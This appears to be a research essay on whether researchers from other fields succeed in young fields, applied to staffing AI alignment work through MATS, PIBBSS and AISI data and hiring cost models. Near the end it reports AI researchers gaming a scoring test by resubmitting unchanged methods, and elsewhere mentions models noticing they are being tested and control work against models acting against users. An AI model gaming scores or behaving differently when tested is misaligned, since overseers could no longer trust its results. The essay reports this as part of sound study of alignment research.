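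This is only an indirect test of the claim about outsiders. If switching into a new field is easy, many of its discoverers should be mid-career people from other fields, as Pasteur was. Wray's explanation, that scientists get resources by reaching the centre of a research community, needs adjusting for a field only a few years old, which hardly has a centre. Its first discoverers must have brought laboratories and contacts from earlier posts, which an established outsider could do more easily than a student. A better test would compare bacteriologists of the same age who came from different professions.

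### Mathematics after the Soviet collapse

The Soviet collapse provides a natural experiment on specialists and generalists. Soviet mathematicians had been stronger in some subfields than in others, and the government had restricted their contact with foreigners. When the restrictions ended, many of their results suddenly reached the West. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis told the *New York Times* in 1990 that one problem had stumped him for 20 years and that Soviet colleagues had already done much work on such problems.

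Teodoridis, Bikard and Vakili (2019), in *Creativity at the Knowledge Frontier*, used this event to study 6,358 mathematicians outside the Soviet Union. They compared people who worked mainly in the subfields with the largest Soviet contributions, such as integral equations, with people who worked elsewhere. To separate specialists from generalists, they calculated

diversification = 1 − √(Σ *p*ₛ²),

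where *p*ₛ is the share of a person's papers from 1980 to 1989 in subfield *s*. Specialists scored 0 because they had published in only one subfield. Generalists were the most diversified tenth, with scores above 0.290.

The table combines the study's estimates of how each group's output changed after 1989, counting papers and the citations they received. It sets generalists in the less affected subfields at 100.

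| | Less affected subfields | Most affected subfields |
|---|---|---|
| Generalists | 100 | 63 |
| Specialists | 78 | 90 |

Specialists gained about 43% relative to generalists (90/63) in the most affected subfields and lost 22% in the others. The results were in the same direction for breakthroughs, which the study defined as the 5% most cited papers of each year.

Teodoridis and colleagues attribute the pattern to the pace of change. When results arrive quickly, specialists understand them sooner and see how to use them. When little is new, specialists run out of fresh combinations, and generalists can borrow ideas from elsewhere. Competition with Soviet emigrants for jobs is an unlikely explanation, because the pattern also appeared in Japan, where there is no record of Soviet mathematicians immigrating. Competition for collaborators may have contributed, since specialists in the most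 affected subfields gained more co-authors than generalists did.

The study is strong evidence about generalists, but its generalists were not outsiders. A mathematician who had divided her papers equally between two branches of pure mathematics for ten years would score 1 − √0.5 = 0.293, just enough to count as a generalist. A physicist entering mathematics for the first time would not have been in the study.

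### Why pace and maturity are different

The experiment also provides little evidence about young fields, because integral equations was an old subject when the Soviet results arrived. Maturity is how much is already known in a field, while pace is how quickly that knowledge grows. A field can be both young and fast-moving, as molecular biology was in the 1950s.

A simple model shows why the difference matters. Let *K* be the years of full-time study needed to learn what a field has established so far, and suppose each year's new work takes another *g* years to learn. A newcomer who studies full-time catches up after *T* years, when *T* = *K* + *gT*, which gives

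*T* = *K* / (1 − *g*).

The table gives *T* for some hypothetical values.

| | Slow (*g* = 0.1) | Fast (*g* = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Young (*K* = 1) | 1.1 years | 2.5 years |
| Mature (*K* = 8) | 8.9 years | 20 years |

An outsider who gives up her old field can catch up with a young one fairly quickly, even if it is moving fast. But no one can stay current in two fast-moving fields, because that would take 1.2 years of study every year. So generalists could struggle in a fast-moving field, as they did in mathematics, even if people who switch to it completely do well.

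The model assumes that new results add to old ones. If new results replace old ones instead, fast progress can reduce what a newcomer has to learn. The age of prize-winning physicists fell around the time of the quantum revolution, and Jones and Weinberg link this to a fall in how much older knowledge physicists needed. The Soviet results, however, mostly added to what Western mathematicians already knew. Teodoridis and colleagues caution that specialists might lose their advantage if a revolution overturns a field's foundations.

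A field's age in years is a poor guide to either quantity. Work on neural networks began in the 1940s, but the field had perhaps a few hundred researchers in the early 1970s and several thousand by the end of the 1980s. Rappa and Debackere found similarly long, slow starts followed by rapid growth, to varying degrees, in each of the dozen or so fields they examined.

In a study of patents described by UCLA Anderson Review, Esposito classed a technical field as fast-moving if its patents cited unusually recent work. Inventors who lost a collaborator to an early death patented less afterwards, and the drop was larger in fast-moving fields. Outsiders who lack contacts might therefore be at a particular disadvantage in such fields, whatever the age of the field. Esposito also concluded that the few new ideas young inventors know are worth more than the many old ones their elders know. That favours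 people with recent knowledge, who may be new graduates or specialists who have kept up.

### The problem of hindsight

Other evidence fits the hypothesis but doesn't test it. The pivot penalty has grown steeper over the decades, as we would expect if fields become harder to enter as they mature. It was also less consistent for research on COVID-19, a disease nobody had studied before. Both patterns have other possible explanations, and neither study grouped fields by how much knowledge they had established.

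Histories of new fields are even weaker evidence, because people call a field preparadigmatic once they know which paradigm it acquired. *Institutionalizing molecular biology in post-war europe* notes that historians usually trace the field's intellectual origins to the 1930s, although it became a recognizable community only around 1960. When Warren Weaver of the Rockefeller Foundation promoted the term "molecular biology" in 1938, he meant a broad programme of studying life with new instruments. The field that became famous in the 1950s was narrower, centred on DNA and proteins. Olby warns that forcing this history into a single "molecular revolution" makes it contrived.

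A physicist in 1938 couldn't have known which new approach to biology would succeed. Earlier biophysicists had tried to explain living matter through colloid chemistry, the study of aggregates of molecules, and molecular biologists largely replaced them. Few people now cite colloid chemistry as an example of outsiders' work in a young field. Experimental psychology is easier to remember because Wundt's students made it a profession.

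Ignoring the fields that failed can make outsiders' chances in young fields look much better than they were. Suppose 100 physicists enter ten young fields, ten in each. Nine of the fields fail, and in the tenth, four physicists make important discoveries. Someone who studies only the tenth field will find that 40% of the physicists succeeded, but the rate across all ten fields is 4%. If 10% of physicists who enter a mature field succeed, the 100 physicists would have had a better chance there, even though the tenth field alone suggests the opposite.

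An unbiased study would list new fields as they appear, for example from the titles of new journals or funding programmes, and follow everyone who enters them. It would compare outsiders with people from the nearest established field, then repeat the comparison in mature fields.

Support for the hypothesis is therefore weak. There is fairly good reason to think that outsiders have less to catch up on in a young field, as in the phage course, but much less reason to think that they outperform people from neighbouring specialties. None of these studies measured whether the difference between the two groups changes as a field matures.

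## What the evidence implies for staffing AI alignment research

Nobody yet knows which approaches to AI alignment will succeed, so people hiring for it can't use hindsight to pick out the valuable newcomers, as historians of molecular biology can. They also disagree about whether the field needs new ideas from people trained in other fields or more people who are very good at machine learning.

### The case for physicists and the case for machine learning

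John Wentworth (2024), in *The Field of AI Alignment*, makes the bluntest case for recruiting from outside the field. By then, he considered his hope that alignment would stop being preparadigmatic "basically dead". He thinks most researchers work on easy problems instead of the ones that could decide humanity's survival. He calls this streetlighting, after the joke about a drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because he can see there.

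Wentworth explains streetlighting mainly by who stays in the field. He imagines two new researchers, Alice and Bob. Alice spends months trying to find a way to get a model to reveal what it knows, correctly realizes that she is getting nowhere, and leaves for policy work. Bob studies debate, in which AI systems argue with each other to help a person judge an answer. He gets small results, so funders keep paying him. Over time the field fills with people like Bob, whether or not their problems matter.

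He proposes recruiting people who can see where to start on the hard problems, especially physicists. He puts the skill needed at roughly "physics postdoc" level, but he doesn't require the credential and has only an undergraduate degree himself. He thinks nothing can substitute for years of technical study. He also wants the physicists to form a community mostly separate from the current field.

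Wentworth's physicists would benefit from long training in another subject, as Ben-David's role hybrids did and Kuhn's newcomers did not. A bright beginner without such training would therefore not qualify.

Wentworth's evidence is mostly his own impression of physicists he has met, including those at ILIAD, an alignment conference devoted to theory. The ILIAD attendees chose to be there, so they are weak evidence about physicists in general. His account of Alice and Bob also applies to physicists, since a physicist who thinks she sees a way into a problem will keep going whether or not it leads anywhere. A reviewer on the forum where he published the essay objected that much of what he calls streetlighting is sensibly choosing problems that people can make progress on.

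*Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, an earlier forum post, argues the opposite. It claims that "basically all deep learning progress has been empirical", often through crude fixes and intuition, and predicts the same for alignment. On this view, a researcher mainly needs to be good at training models and running experiments on them.

Employers' preferences fit this view better. Ryan Kidd co-directs MATS, a fellowship that trains AI safety researchers. In *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a January 2026 interview with The Cognitive Revolution, he describes three kinds of researcher. Connectors turn theoretical arguments into new lines of experiment, iterators develop existing lines, and amplifiers manage other researchers. Kidd says employers most want iterators. Hardly anyone advertises for connectors, because good connectors usually lead organizations already.

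MATS based these categories on 31 interviews it reported in 2024. According to a summary of *Talent needs of technical AI safety teams*, the large AI companies wanted experienced iterators with machine-learning backgrounds to clear a backlog of experiments.

This is good evidence about which jobs exist but weak evidence about who will have the next important idea. An employer with a backlog will hire people who can clear it. If the founders of new approaches rarely start by answering a job advertisement, employers' preferences can't settle whether Wentworth is right about where those founders will come from.

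### Conditions in different kinds of alignment work

Outsiders did best in contests such as InnoCentive's, where insiders had stated the problem and could check the answer. Only some areas of alignment meet those conditions. The table gives a rough judgment for four kinds of work. Interpretability researchers try to explain what happens inside a model. Evaluations test what a model can or will do, and control researchers design safeguards that should hold even if the model works against its users.

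| Work | Agreed problem | Checkable answer | What an outsider must learn | Need for insiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing known failures | Yes, once a good test exists | Quickly, though the test may miss part of the failure | How to train language models | Low for public models, high for unreleased ones |
| Interpretability | Partly | Partly, by changing the model and seeing what happens | Mathematics and a young, fast-growing literature | Moderate |
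| Evaluations and control | Partly, for a specified threat | Partly, because a model may notice the test | Software, plus the subject of the threat | High for the newest models |
| Theory | No | A proof can be checked, but its relevance is hard to judge | Earlier arguments about alignment | High at first, to explain the problem |

The alignment literature is young, but most of the work also draws on machine learning, which has a large literature. Delbrück similarly found that he needed genetics as well when he took up phages. Machine learning also moves quickly, and in mathematics, specialists did better than generalists when new results came rapidly. Theoretical alignment work depends less on the latest models, so a slow start is less of a disadvantage for an outsider there.

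Funders would also find success hardest to recognize in theoretical work. *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* argues that, without a mature science of AI, it is prohibitively difficult to build an organization that reliably tells real solutions from fake ones. If so, a funder who hired a brilliant physicist and a mediocre one might not be able to tell for years which was better.

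In model evaluations, the labels "insider" and "outsider" can mislead. A virologist who tests whether a model could help someone make a dangerous virus is an outsider to machine learning but an expert on the question she is asking. An evaluation team needs people like her whether or not outsiders are more original.

MATS's *Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles* provides some data on how these areas differ, based on which applicants mentors chose to rank for the summer 2026 fellowship. Its regression coefficients imply the following odds ratios for an applicant who scored one standard deviation higher on an attribute, with the other scores held equal.

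| Attribute | Interpretability | Capability evaluations | Control and oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 3.2 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| Research skills | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Machine-learning engineering | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Software engineering | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| Soft skills | 1.2 | 0.7 | 1.6 |

The figure for mathematics in interpretability stands out and gives some support to recruiting mathematicians and physicists for that work. Mentors ranked only 41 to 60 applicants in each area, and MATS gives no margins of error, so most of the smaller differences may be due to chance. (According to MATS's written summary, control mentors weighed mathematics strongly negatively, but the coefficient MATS reports is slightly positive.) The ratios also describe which applicants mentors wanted, not which ones went on to do good research.

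### How MATS discounts experience from other fields

MATS gives applicants for experimental work full credit for research experience directly related to the projects they want, 85% for adjacent experience and 60% for distant experience. Suppose a physicist and a machine-learning researcher would each score 8 out of 10 for research before this discount. If MATS classes the physicist's work as distant, her research score falls to 4.8. Research counts for half of the total, so her total falls by 1.6 points out of 10.

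MATS's *Are the composite weights right?* calls these discounts "essentially optimal" because changing them hardly improved predictions of which applicants mentors ranked. But the test varied the credit for distant experience only between 40% and 70%, so it never tried full credit. It also covered only people who had reached the final stage, most of them through a screen that used the discount, so it left out capable outsiders whom the discount had excluded.

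The same analysis found that mathematics deserved more weight than MATS gave it (23% instead of 7%) and that machine-learning engineering deserved none. The engineering result is probably misleading, because most people in the sample had passed a screen that counted engineering, and the engineering score had a small positive association with ranking in each of the three areas above.

### What the programmes have recorded

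PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems) comes closest to testing recruitment from other disciplines. It pairs researchers who study intelligent behaviour in nature or society with mentors from alignment. Its 2022 program ran for 12 weeks with 20 fellows, including about five from philosophy, four from neuroscience and cognitive science, four from physics and complex systems, and three from biology.

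PIBBSS's *Retrospective* on its 2024 fellowship lists 12 projects. Matthew Clarke, who came from biomedical research, studied sparse autoencoders, tools that split a model's internal activity into separate features. He found that some features tend to occur together, which challenges the assumption that they are independent. Yevgeny Liokumovich, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, worked on singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that some researchers use to study how models develop during training. Both men applied skills they already had, as the crystallographer did with the toxicology problem.

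Six of eight PIBBSS mentors rated the outcomes 7 out of 10 or higher, and one described a fellow's work as "a 70th percentile paper" in its area of interpretability. These are respectable results for three months' work. However, the mentors had helped produce the work they rated, and nobody rated a matched group of machine-learning specialists on the same scale. PIBBSS also concluded that fellows doing experiments needed more technical support.

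Clem Von Stengel, who led the 2024 PIBBSS fellowship, argues that basic research on minds, agency and learning is valuable in a range of scenarios. Commenting as clem acs, Von Stengel agreed that PIBBSS should publish how it selects applicants and sets research priorities, and did not think PIBBSS was doing this very well. Without that information, it is hard to tell how much of the outsiders' results to attribute to the programme's skill at choosing people.

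The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is spending far more. Its Alignment Project received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions, shortlisted 101 and funded 60, according to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The £27 million available averages about £450,000 per funded project. AISI says alignment needs ideas and tools from many fields, and the grants cover subjects such as mathematics, economics and cognitive science.

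One group, led by the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, will apply the economics of incentives and information to AI systems. They will study, among other things, what designers gain by making a system forget, an option economists don't have with people. In another project, the theoretical physicist Eva Silverstein is working with Surya Ganguli, who has long studied neural networks, on a training method whose outcome should be easier to predict.

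One of the grants went to AI insiders, three principal investigators at the ELLIS Institute, and will pay five researchers for two years to study whether models can detect that they are being tested (ELLIS Institute, 2026). Insiders and outsiders passed the same selection, so comparing their results could eventually be useful, but the project has no results yet.

MATS has the largest record, but it mostly trains people for AI safety and does not specifically recruit outsiders. Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that the median fellow is 27, that about 15% have doctorates and that 20% have not finished a first degree. Of 446 past fellows, 80% had found permanent work in AI safety, a figure that includes some independent researchers on grants. Fellows who arrived with research experience did much better on average. Kidd did not break the results down by discipline.

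*Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* looked at more than 600 alumni of nine programmes and also found that around 80% were still in AI safety, though it calls this result preliminary. Neither figure shows what the programmes achieved, because MATS accepts only about one applicant in twenty, and many of those it accepts might have found work in AI safety anyway.

Alumni's own accounts raise another doubt. In a 2025 MATS survey, 32 respondents credited the programme with improving their skills, 30 with strengthening their CVs, 24 with providing professional contacts and 21 with providing a mentor's reference. Better skills add to what the field can do, but a better CV may only help one person get a job that would otherwise have gone to someone equally good.

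MATS (2026) says it made about 120 offers for summer 2026 and put about 63 more applicants on a waiting list. MATS could learn much more about what the fellowship adds by following those on the list who never got a place, especially if it recorded each person's original field.

Applications are a poor guide to performance. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* reports that they accounted for 8% to 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings, in three groups of 55 to 67 fellows. MATS also found that scores on a coding test predicted who got in but not how well mentors rated them afterwards, and recommends giving the test less weight. That recommendation may go too far, because people admitted despite low coding scores presumably had other strengths, which would hide the value of coding skill among those who got in.

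### A hiring example

An employer pays for failures as well as successes, unlike the organizer of a contest, and also spends senior researchers' time on supervision. Let *p* be the probability that a hire produces an important result, *V* what the result is worth to the employer, *W* the salary, *h* the hours of supervision and *c* the value of an hour of a senior researcher's time. The expected gain from the hire is

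*pV* − *W* − *hc*.

Suppose an organization can hire either a machine-learning specialist or a physicist for a two-year post. The figures below are invented, though the salary falls between the $100,000 to $170,000 Kidd gave for one non-profit and the roughly $350,000 he gave for junior engineers at large AI companies.

- Each hire earns $200,000 a year.
- An hour of senior time is worth $500.
- The specialist needs two hours of supervision a week. The physicist needs eight in the first year and two in the second.
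- The specialist has a 20% chance of a result worth $5 million.

With 50 working weeks a year, the specialist needs 200 hours of supervision and costs $500,000 in total. The physicist needs 500 hours and costs $650,000. The specialist's expected gain is 0.2 × $5 million − $500,000, or $500,000. The physicist matches that when *pV* is $1.15 million. If her success would also be worth $5 million, she needs a 23% chance of success.

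A physicist might be less likely to succeed but, if they do, produce something more valuable, such as a method that opens a new line of research. The employer's alternatives matter too, as the table shows.

| Value of the physicist's success | Success rate she needs if the post would otherwise stay empty | If a specialist is available | If a specialist is available and senior time is scarce |
|---|---|---|---|
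| $5 million | 13% | 23% | 38% |
| $10 million | 6.5% | 11.5% | 19% |
| $20 million | 3.3% | 5.8% | 9.5% |

The last column assumes that the organization has only 1,000 hours of senior time over the two years, which is enough to supervise five specialists or two physicists. It also assumes that the organization could fill all of those posts and has no other use for the time. Five specialists would produce an expected $3 million after salaries, so each physicist would have to produce an expected $1.5 million after salary to match them.

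Kidd's account of the job market suggests that the first and last columns may both be realistic. Hiring managers told MATS that they had money but that people who met their standard were extremely hard to find, so some posts stay empty. Kidd also said that growing organizations mainly ask whether a candidate is good enough to justify the extra management. One manager at Anthropic had 18 people reporting to them. An outsider who needs four times as much attention in her first year would be very hard for such a manager to take on, even at a modest salary.

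A four-year appointment helps the outsider because the extra supervision still costs $150,000 while the expected results double, if the chances per year stay the same. The physicist would then need a 43% chance against the specialist's 40%, instead of 23% against 20%. This calculation ignores any improvement as she learns, which could matter more, since the physicists who entered molecular biology took four to eight years to do their best-known work. It also assumes that alignment will still need her answer by then.

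The calculation is different if the organization runs a contest instead of hiring. Suppose it offers a single $500,000 prize for the $5 million result, and 100 outsiders each have a 1% chance of producing it. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%, so the contest's expected value is about $2.9 million after paying the prize but before the cost of judging. Employing all 100 people would cost $65 million.

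But the cost of judging entries can cancel the whole gain. At $500 an hour, the organization breaks even if each entry takes about 57 hours to check. A proposed fix for a known failure might take only an hour of a person's time, because a computer can run the tests. A new theory of how advanced AI systems will behave could easily take more than 57 hours, and the judges might still disagree.

### When AI systems do the well-specified work

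AI systems are now a cheaper way to work on some of the problems that would suit a contest. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested this on ten failures, including deception and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief). For each failure, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours reading the literature, proposing training methods, trying them on a small public model and sharing their results.

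The best methods reduced all ten failures. They also worked on tests that the AI researchers had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large. Results from training against a single test did not generalize, so the team used three to five tests for each failure. The organizer of a human contest would need to do the same and keep at least one test secret.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 people, who had worked on technical AI safety for an average of 2.5 years, for ideas on seven of the failures. Each person had up to eight hours. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours. Five AI researchers at about $4 an hour each would cost roughly $130 for that time, excluding the computers used for training. A person working for eight hours at the study's rate of $150 an hour would cost $1,200.

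The comparison was unequal because the people could not test and revise their ideas, while the automated result was the best of about 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both points, and add that researchers at leading AI companies might have produced stronger ideas. The automated method could still be useful to an employer who can buy 150 attempts cheaply.

The AI researchers did about as well in 30 runs that started from a human idea as in 30 where they chose their own direction. All the human ideas came from people who had already published on the failure in question, so this result does not show that outsiders have nothing to add. The AI researchers behaved much like specialists fixed on familiar solutions. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods used the same basic approach, which came from the existing literature.

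Chen and colleagues tried to correct this by accepting only methods that another model judged novel. In broader tests of behaviour, the resulting method did much better on power seeking but worse on sycophancy. So an unfamiliar idea from another field might help or hurt, and a team with a good test can now find out quickly which it does.

The most important limit for staffing is that these failures already had public tests. Chen and colleagues warn that their results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard for people to supervise, and that an AI researcher has nothing to optimize when a failure is new or rare. They suggest that people choose or build the tests, AI systems search for methods, and people then refine those methods.

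This reduces the value of hiring anyone, specialist or outsider, just to try variations on a known method. Suppose AI systems can do half of the specialist's work in the example at almost no cost. Her expected contribution falls to $500,000, just enough to cover her salary and supervision. A physicist whose work AI systems can't do would then need a 13% chance of a $5 million result, down from 23%.

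Automation could also help outsiders directly, as Kinect did for people who had never worked on motion sensing. Kidd expects AI systems to reduce the technical skill people need to contribute, and to increase demand for those who can manage both people and AI systems. But someone still has to recognize bad results. Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly AI systems resubmitting an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance. An outsider who doesn't know how a test can go wrong may miss less obvious problems.

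### Choosing how to involve outsiders

Hiring a single outsider into a team of specialists makes most sense when she brings specific expertise the team lacks, such as knowledge of viruses for an evaluation or a branch of mathematics for interpretability. Little evidence supports hiring someone merely because she is new to the field. The pivot penalty suggests that a typical researcher does worse after a large change of subject. The newcomer might also end up doing the same work as the rest of the team with less practice.

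Pairing the outsider with a specialist takes time from the specialist's own research. If the specialist in the example gave her a day a week for two years, the employer would lose a fifth of an expected $1 million, or $200,000. With the outsider's success worth $10 million, the pairing is worthwhile if it raises her chance of success by more than two percentage points. Such a gain is plausible, since inventors who entered new fields lost less of their patents' value when they worked with experts, but nobody has measured it in alignment. Wentworth's separate community would give up much of this help to protect unusual ideas from the field's current tastes. Physicists could probably keep most of that protection by running their own seminars and conferences while still working with people who know how real models behave.

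Retraining is useful partly because it tests whether an outsider can do alignment research. The autumn 2026 fellowship at MATS lasts about ten weeks and provides $5,000 a month for living costs and $8,000 a month for computing, a total of about $29,000, plus housing and meals. Five hours a week of a mentor's time would add $25,000 at the rate in the example. After an earlier programme, MATS mentors thought that 41% of the fellows they evaluated could get a job offer from an AI safety team within a year. If the same share of outsiders reached that standard, finding each one would cost about $132,000, excluding housing and meals.

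Suppose that outsiders have a 10% chance of a $10 million result on average, but those who pass the trial have an 18% chance. Hiring outsiders at random would bring an expected gain of $350,000, less than hiring the specialist would. Hiring them after a trial would bring about $1 million. But if those who passed were no more likely to succeed than other outsiders, the gain would be only about $220,000. The value of retraining therefore depends heavily on whether mentors can tell who will do important work, and ratings after a few months fall far short of showing that they can.

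Publishing problems for outside groups to solve saves the most time for senior researchers, if insiders can write good tests. It suits fixing known failures and answering some well-defined questions in interpretability. AI systems can increasingly work on these same problems for a few hundred dollars, so an organization should probably try AI systems before it offers a large prize. Outside groups would add more by finding failures that nobody has a test for, or by designing tests that are harder to game.

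Theorists can rarely state their problems precisely enough for a contest. Grants to established outside groups, like the grants the Alignment Project makes, seem more suitable because such a group can spend time working out what the problem is and can supervise its own junior researchers. The funder avoids most of the management but still has to judge the work, so it would need reviewers who understand the group's methods and others who know enough about AI systems to notice when the theory no longer describes them.
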